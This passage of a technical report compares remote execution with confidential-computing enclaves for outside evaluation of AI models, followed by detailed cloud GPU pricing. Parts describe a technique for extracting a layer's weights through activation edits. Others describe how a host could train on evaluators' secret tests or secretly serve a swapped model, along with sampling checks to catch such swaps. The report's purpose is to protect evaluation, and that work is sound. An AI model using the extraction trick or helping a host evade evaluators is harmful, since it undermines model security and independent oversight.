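Tinker, a commercial service from the US company Thinking Machines Lab, lets researchers run the training loop on their own computers. The loop calls Tinker to compute gradients, update an adapter or generate text from an open-weight model. Researchers can change the loop whenever they like without managing any GPUs.

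A developer with a secret model would probably keep the adapter on its own servers, since the adapter's dimensions reveal the model's width. Evaluators could still query the fine-tuned model, which is often enough to show whether a hidden ability has come back. But the developer would see the evaluators' training examples and learn which ability they were looking for.

Remote execution has its greatest speed advantage in large training jobs. It avoids the 42 to 48% overhead that CC mode added to LoRA in Verma and Drean's tests, and servers outside an enclave can use GPUDirect RDMA to exchange data. So for now, remote execution is the more practical way to let outsiders do full fine-tuning on a trillion-parameter model.

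### Could a developer offer this for a closed model?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could adopt their system and still keep model weights secret, but no developer seems to offer outsiders regular access to a closed model's activations. Lack of experience with the technology is probably not the main reason, since by 2021 Anthropic had an internal system called Garçon, which lets its researchers attach arbitrary code to models on a remote cluster. Each researcher needs a separate copy of the model, because sharing one wouldn't be safe.

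NDIF's own protections wouldn't be enough for a secret model. Users work with a copy of the shared weights instead of accessing them directly, which stops them from damaging the model for others but not from taking the weights. Theft isn't a concern for NDIF because the weights are already public.

Blocking access to the weights wouldn't be enough either, because a researcher who can edit a layer's input and save its output can calculate the layer's weights. The edited part of Llama in the truth-and-lie example multiplies 14,336 inputs by a matrix to produce 4,096 outputs. If the researcher sets one input to 1 and the rest to 0, the output is one column of that matrix. A 14,336-token prompt, with a different input set to 1 at each token, would reveal the entire matrix in a single request. The saved output would be only 117 MB at two bytes per number.

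A developer would therefore have to restrict the operations researchers can use and the data they can save, as it would in an enclave. Charnock and colleagues also suggest temporary accounts, audit trails and non-disclosure agreements. These measures are easier to enforce on the developer's own servers, where staff can record every operation and investigate anything suspicious. An enclave that hides the researcher's tests would also hide much of this evidence.

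### Remote execution and the enclave compared

| | Remote execution on the developer's servers | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the weights | The developer and anyone who breaks into its servers | Approved software inside the enclave |
| Who sees the researcher's code and prompts | The developer sees both | The developer usually reads the code but can't see the prompts |
| Proof that the stated model ran | Only the developer's word | Attestation of the software, which can check the weights against a hash |
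| Speed | Normal GPU speed, plus a short delay per request | 33–38% more time with hooks on eight H200s, and slow exchanges between servers |
| Freedom to run new code | Whatever the developer permits, with no new image to attest | Any code both sides approve, or settings and operations they have agreed on in advance |

An enclave protects weights from the machine's owner. If the developer owns the machine, this mainly guards against intruders and disloyal staff. Remote execution and enclaves both protect the weights from researchers by controlling what researchers can do and export, so a developer that trusts its own servers gains little extra protection from an enclave. An enclave is much more valuable when a cloud company or the evaluator owns the machine.

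Remote execution also takes less preparation. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, so losing a day to enclave setup would have been serious. NDIF's queue accepts requests at any hour, whereas the 2024 enclave trial needed everyone online at once. If something goes wrong, the host's engineers can use their normal profilers and debuggers, although an outside researcher might see only an error message.

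NDIF's users also have much more freedom than a developer would probably allow with secret weights. They can change an experiment and rerun it in seconds, partly because nobody has to check whether they are stealing the model. For a closed model, human review could take as long as it does with an enclave. Remote execution would remove only the work of rebuilding, attesting and restarting the image, most of which an enclave with a fixed image also avoids.

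### What the host could do with the tests

The biggest drawback of remote execution is that the host sees the tests and could train on them. This rules it out for secret benchmarks such as the AILuminate prompts in the Gemini pilot. This exposure matters less for a lie-detection probe built from public examples, or for exploratory work where the researcher doesn't yet know what to test.

Researchers can hide their code from the host by running it on their own computers. In Petals, a peer-to-peer system that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared with NDIF, the servers can send activations to the researcher, who changes them and sends them back. On a 60 MB/s network, this was much slower than NDIF for activation patching. It is also a poor fit for a closed model, because the developer would have to hand over raw activations.

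The host could also answer with a different model, perhaps a safer one than its customers use. NDIF's users can guard against this by repeating an experiment on their own copy of the open weights. Users of a closed model can only compare some answers with those from the public API. That would expose a crude swap but not a few altered answers.

An enclave doesn't fully solve this problem either. Attestation can prove which weights the researcher tested, but not that customers get the same ones. Beers and Toner wrote that a future version of OpenMined's system could guard against swapping an audited model for an unaudited one. One way to do this would be to serve customers from enclaves too and let outsiders compare the hashes of the weights.

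### Putting the same interface inside an enclave

The two approaches can work together. An enclave could run an NDIF-style server as its fixed, attested image. The researcher's laptop would check the attestation and encrypt the intervention graph so that only the enclave could read it. The server would run the graph on the loaded model, check the saved values against the agreed export rules and return them encrypted. The developer would never see the prompts, and the researcher could send a new experiment without changing the image.

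An intervention graph would suit this arrangement well because the enclave could check each graph against an allow-list and add its hash to a signed record. The version of NNsight in the paper supports 217 basic PyTorch operations, which makes such a list practical. Ordinary Python would be harder to check. The allow-list wouldn't stop the matrix trick, which uses only permitted operations, so the export rules would need to block it.

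The closest existing hybrid is Pour Demain's demonstration of vllm-lens with access controls in a Tinfoil enclave, but its published test used an open model, GLM-5.1. The proposed Evaluation Instrumentation Interface follows the same idea. PySyft already accepts remotely submitted code in an enclave, though both sides have to approve the code. No one seems to have published a test of NDIF's software in an enclave. The software is open-source, but at least two parts would need changing. NDIF's front end handles requests outside the model server, so the requests would have to stay encrypted until they reached the enclave. NNsight's PyTorch hooks would probably run slower because kernel launches are slow in CC mode.

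Sharing one enclave among evaluators would save money, but each evaluator would have to trust the software to keep their secrets from the others. A long wait might also reveal that someone else was running a large job. Giving each evaluator a separate enclave avoids this, but requires another copy of the model.

A simpler combination uses the two systems at different stages. Researchers could first explore the real model through remote execution, using prompts they don't mind revealing, to find the right layer or steering strength. They can't find these with a mock model. They could then finalize the code and run the secret tests in an enclave.

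The researcher could also use the enclave to check that the remote service ran the right model. The developer would commit to a hash of the weights in advance, and the researcher would later choose some requests at random and repeat them in an enclave, allowing for small rounding differences between servers. If the developer had used a different model for one request in ten, a check of 30 requests would miss every swap only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). If the developer had done so for one request in a thousand, the same check would miss it 97% of the time, so researchers should always repeat the requests that matter most to their conclusions.

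## Who can rent this hardware, and at what price?

A researcher with a cloud account can rent a confidential GPU by the hour. But Microsoft and Google put only one GPU in each enclave, which isn't enough for the largest models, so anyone who needs eight has to go to a smaller company. Verda, a European cloud company, charged about $75 an hour for a server with eight B200s and about $95 for one with eight B300s on 24 November 2026, according to its price list, *Confidential compute for sensitive AI workloads*.

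### Single GPUs from the large clouds

Microsoft's Azure cloud has offered confidential H100s since September 2024. *General Availability* (Hande, 2024) recommended them at launch for small and medium-sized models, such as GPT-2 and Llama 2. In March 2026, Microsoft still listed only this family of confidential GPU machines, each with a single 94 GB H100.

On 7 November 2026, Microsoft's confidential H100 machine cost $6.98 an hour in the East US 2 region and $7.89 in two other US regions, according to an independent price list, CloudPrice's *Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5*. CloudPrice's *Standard_NC40ads_H100_v5* lists the same starting price for the ordinary version, so Microsoft apparently charges nothing extra for confidential computing. But it offers the ordinary machine in 28 regions and the confidential one in four. Customers may also have to request a larger quota, and Microsoft warns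 that a quota doesn't guarantee capacity.

Google charges extra and restricts how customers can book. In September 2026, its confidential H100 machine, the type used in the Gemini pilot, was available in three zones, in Iowa, Ohio and the Netherlands (Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*). Customers can't reserve it or rent it on demand. Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* lists two other options. Spot machines are cheap, but Google can take them back at any time. Flex-start machines start when capacity becomes available and run for at most seven days.

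At flex-start prices, a confidential machine cost about $5.30 an hour, 11% more than an ordinary one. Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* listed the ordinary machine at $4.79 an hour in September. As of June, Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* listed an hourly surcharge of 46 cents for the GPU and just under 6 cents for the machine's virtual CPUs and memory. Google planned new flex-start prices for November, so the total may have changed since.

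The RTX PRO 6000, the slower Blackwell card, is much easier to get. Google offers it in 36 zones and accepts reservations. The ordinary machine cost $2.25 an hour with flex-start in September. Google waived the confidential surcharge until the machine became generally available, which its release notes date to 7 August. The June price list doesn't include the current surcharge.

This enclave is also weaker, because Google pairs the card with AMD's older SEV instead of SEV-SNP. As Verda's *Confidential Computing* explains, SEV-SNP also prevents the hypervisor from replaying, remapping or corrupting a virtual machine's memory. Verda rents the same card with SEV-SNP for $2.78 an hour.

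Amazon doesn't seem to offer NVIDIA's CC mode. It relies on its own Nitro hardware to isolate virtual machines, and AWS, its cloud division, states that its staff have no way to access them or the data customers send to a GPU. In September 2025, AWS added attestation for machines with GPUs, so that customers can check which software is running (AWS, 2025). Because the GPU isn't in CC mode, a researcher would probably avoid the slowdowns described so far, but the researcher and the developer would both have to trust Amazon, which designs the hardware, operates it and vouches for the software.

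### Eight GPUs from smaller companies

Verda's confidential servers cost $9.32 per GPU-hour with B200s and $11.92 with B300s, or half as much on spot terms. Customers have to rent all eight GPUs in a server. Verda has enclaves that span several servers on its roadmap but doesn't offer them yet.

Verda charges either about 3% or more than 50% extra for CC mode, depending on which of its ordinary prices is current. Verda's *On-demand NVIDIA® GPU instances* lists $6.11 for a B200 and $7.50 for a B300, and gpu-cost.pages.dev's *NVIDIA B200 rental price per hour* (2026) dates both figures to June. The confidential machines cost 53 to 59% more than that. But Verda's undated *Full-stack AI* lists an ordinary B300 at $11.57, which makes the premium only 3%. The B200 price in Verda's *Instant GPU clusters with InfiniBand™*, also undated, is $9.14, within 2% of the confidential price, although it applies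 to clusters of several servers. Verda probably raised all its prices after the summer, which would make the true premium about 3%. A buyer could check this by comparing both prices on the same day.

Corvex, a US cloud company, may be another supplier. In March, its *Encrypted NVIDIA NVSwitch and NVIDIA NVLink fabric protect data in use* (2026) announced a completed production deployment on eight-GPU B200 servers, with Intel's TDX and attestation of both CPU and GPU. But in August, Data Center Frontier's *Corvex Tests a Faster Path to Liquid-Cooled AI Infrastructure* still described the company as developing confidential computing. These accounts can both be true, since a verified deployment isn't necessarily available to rent. There seems to be no public price for it. Researchers could also ask Tinfoil and Phala, which have run enclaves of eight H200s.

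These are the offers with their prices per GPU-hour:

| Provider and GPUs per enclave | Where | Terms | With CC mode | Without CC mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, one H100 | Four regions | Pay as you go, within a quota | From $6.98 (7 Nov 2026) | From $6.98 (undated) |
| Google, one H100 | Three zones | Spot or flex-start | $5.30 (June surcharge, September base price) | $4.79 (Sept 2026) |
| Google, one RTX PRO 6000 | 36 zones | On demand, spot, flex-start or reserved | $2.25 plus an unknown surcharge | $2.25 (Sept 2026) |
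| Verda, one RTX PRO 6000 | Not listed | On demand or spot | $2.78 (24 Nov 2026) | Not found |
| Verda, eight B200s | Not listed | On demand or spot | $9.32 (24 Nov 2026) | $6.11 (June 2026) or $9.14 (undated) |
| Verda, eight B300s | Not listed | On demand or spot | $11.92 (24 Nov 2026) | $7.50 (June 2026) or $11.57 (undated) |
| Corvex, eight B200s | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

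The developer also has to agree to send its weights to the provider's data centre. CC mode doesn't protect against sophisticated physical attacks, so a developer might accept Microsoft or Google but refuse a company it knows less well.

### Why so few capable GPUs are for rent

Data centres contain far more H100s than anyone can rent with CC mode, because the mode works only if the rest of the server supports it. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* covers the permitted combinations of GPU, firmware, driver and mode. For an enclave with one H100 or H200, NVIDIA required all of the following in August 2025:

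- a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's equivalent
- version 1.8.0 of the GPU firmware
- a recent Linux kernel on the host, which for Intel CPUs had to be a specially modified version of 6.12
- Ubuntu 24.04 inside the virtual machine

NVIDIA sets a separate minimum of a 570-series driver and firmware 1.7.0 for enclaves of eight Hopper GPUs. Operators whose servers fall short have to upgrade first, which carries some risk. With firmware 1.6.0, a GPU in Protected PCIe mode could disappear from the server during startup. Operators who install 1.8.0 can't go back to 1.7.1 or earlier, even if the new version causes problems for their other customers.

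Each cloud provider supports its own selection of operating systems. NVIDIA's notes specify Ubuntu 24.04, but Azure lists only 22.04 for its confidential H100s, and Google supports 22.04 and one of its own operating systems. An enclave image that both sides have reviewed for one cloud may therefore need changes and another review before it can run on a different one.

A combination of hardware and software can also stop working during a project. In June 2025, remote attestation stopped working on Google's TDX and SEV-SNP machines running Ubuntu 25.04. That October, a firmware update changed the format of AMD's attestation reports, and Google warned that older software for reading them might break. Researchers can keep their own machine image fixed, but they can't stop the provider from updating the firmware.

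The provider also has to turn on confidential computing. In September 2026, Google rented out servers with eight H100s for $4.79 per GPU per hour, the same rate as its single-H100 servers, and servers with eight B200s for $64.44 an hour. Google did not list either eight-GPU server as confidential, although NVIDIA supports eight-GPU enclaves on both kinds of GPU.

### The bill for 1,000 GPU-hours

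Suppose an interpretability job takes 1,000 GPU-hours on ordinary machines. If CC mode adds 38%, as in the slower of the two published tests with hooks, the job takes 1,380 GPU-hours. Before any idle time, it would cost this much:

| Machine | 1,000 GPU-hours without CC mode | 1,380 GPU-hours with CC mode | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure H100, East US 2 | $6,980 | $9,632 | 38% |
| Google H100, flex-start | $4,790 | $7,317 | 53% |
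| Verda B300, at the undated ordinary price | $11,570 | $16,450 | 42% |

The table doesn't compare providers fairly, because a B300 does more work in an hour than an H100. A model the size of GLM-5 also wouldn't fit on the single GPU that Azure or Google offers. On eight Google machines, the ordinary job would finish in 125 hours, but the confidential one would take 172.5, just over Google's seven-day limit of 168 hours.

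The slowdown on Verda's B300s could be as high as 83%, according to the earlier estimate for eager mode. At that slowdown, the job would take 1,830 GPU-hours and cost about $21,800.

Customers also pay while the GPUs are waiting. Suppose the researcher spends two hours setting up the server and then makes thirty changes, as in the earlier example, each with 27 minutes for approval and just under six for a restart. On eight B300s with the 38% slowdown, the full bill looks like this:

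| Part of the job | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The computation itself | 1,000 | $11,920 |
| Slowdown from CC mode | 380 | $4,530 |
| Setting up | 16 | $191 |
| Waiting for approvals | 108 | $1,287 |
| Restarts | 23 | $270 |
| Total | 1,527 | $18,198 |

That is 57% more than the ordinary job costs. The approvals are fairly cheap here because everyone responds immediately. If a reviewer doesn't answer until the next morning, the 16 idle hours cost $1,526, and three such nights would cost about as much as the entire slowdown.

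Turning the server off during long waits saves money if the provider stops charging while it's off, since a restart costs only about $9. But someone else may have taken the capacity by the time approval arrives, and Google doesn't allow reservations for its confidential H100s. On Verda, the researcher also has to restart the server through the company's website or API, because a reboot command given inside the virtual machine shuts it down without starting it again.

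### When the premium matters more than the slowdown

If CC mode raises the hourly price by a fraction *p* and the running time by a fraction *a*, it multiplies the bill by (1 + *p*)(1 + *a*), so the larger fraction adds more to the bill. Google's 11% premium therefore adds more than the slowdown does for any job that CC mode lengthens by less than 11%. Scoring prompts with a patched serving program is usually such a job, and even a 3% premium would usually add more to the bill than the slowdown.

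For work with Python hooks, the slowdown matters more than the price premium at Azure and Google, and at Verda if its premium is really 3%. If the June prices were still the right comparison, Verda's 59% premium on the B300 would outweigh a 38% slowdown.

Better software could save much more money than switching to a cheaper provider. If hooks recorded in a CUDA graph ran as fast as standard vLLM did in the published tests, the 1,000-hour job would need about 315 GPU-hours in the enclave and cost about $3,800 on Verda's B300s.

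Spot prices reduce the cost if the work can tolerate interruptions. At $5.96 per GPU-hour, the 1,380 hours would cost $8,225, less than the ordinary job at the undated on-demand price. Spot rental suits collecting activations from many separate texts, where an interruption loses only the latest batch. It works less well for an exploratory session, because the researcher would have to repeat attestation and reload the weights after each interruption.

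### Who pays?

It isn't clear who paid for the machines in the pilots. Google ran the Gemini test on its own cloud, so it probably covered the cost. The amount would have been small, since a single confidential H100 costs about $127 a day at the flex-start price.

An eight-GPU server is a much bigger expense for a university group or a small non-profit. At Verda's November price, renting eight B300s for 30 days costs about $69,000. No public computing programme or research-credit scheme seems to advertise confidential GPUs, and NDIF's free service runs without CC mode. General cloud credits might pay for Azure's or Google's confidential machines, but those have only one GPU each.
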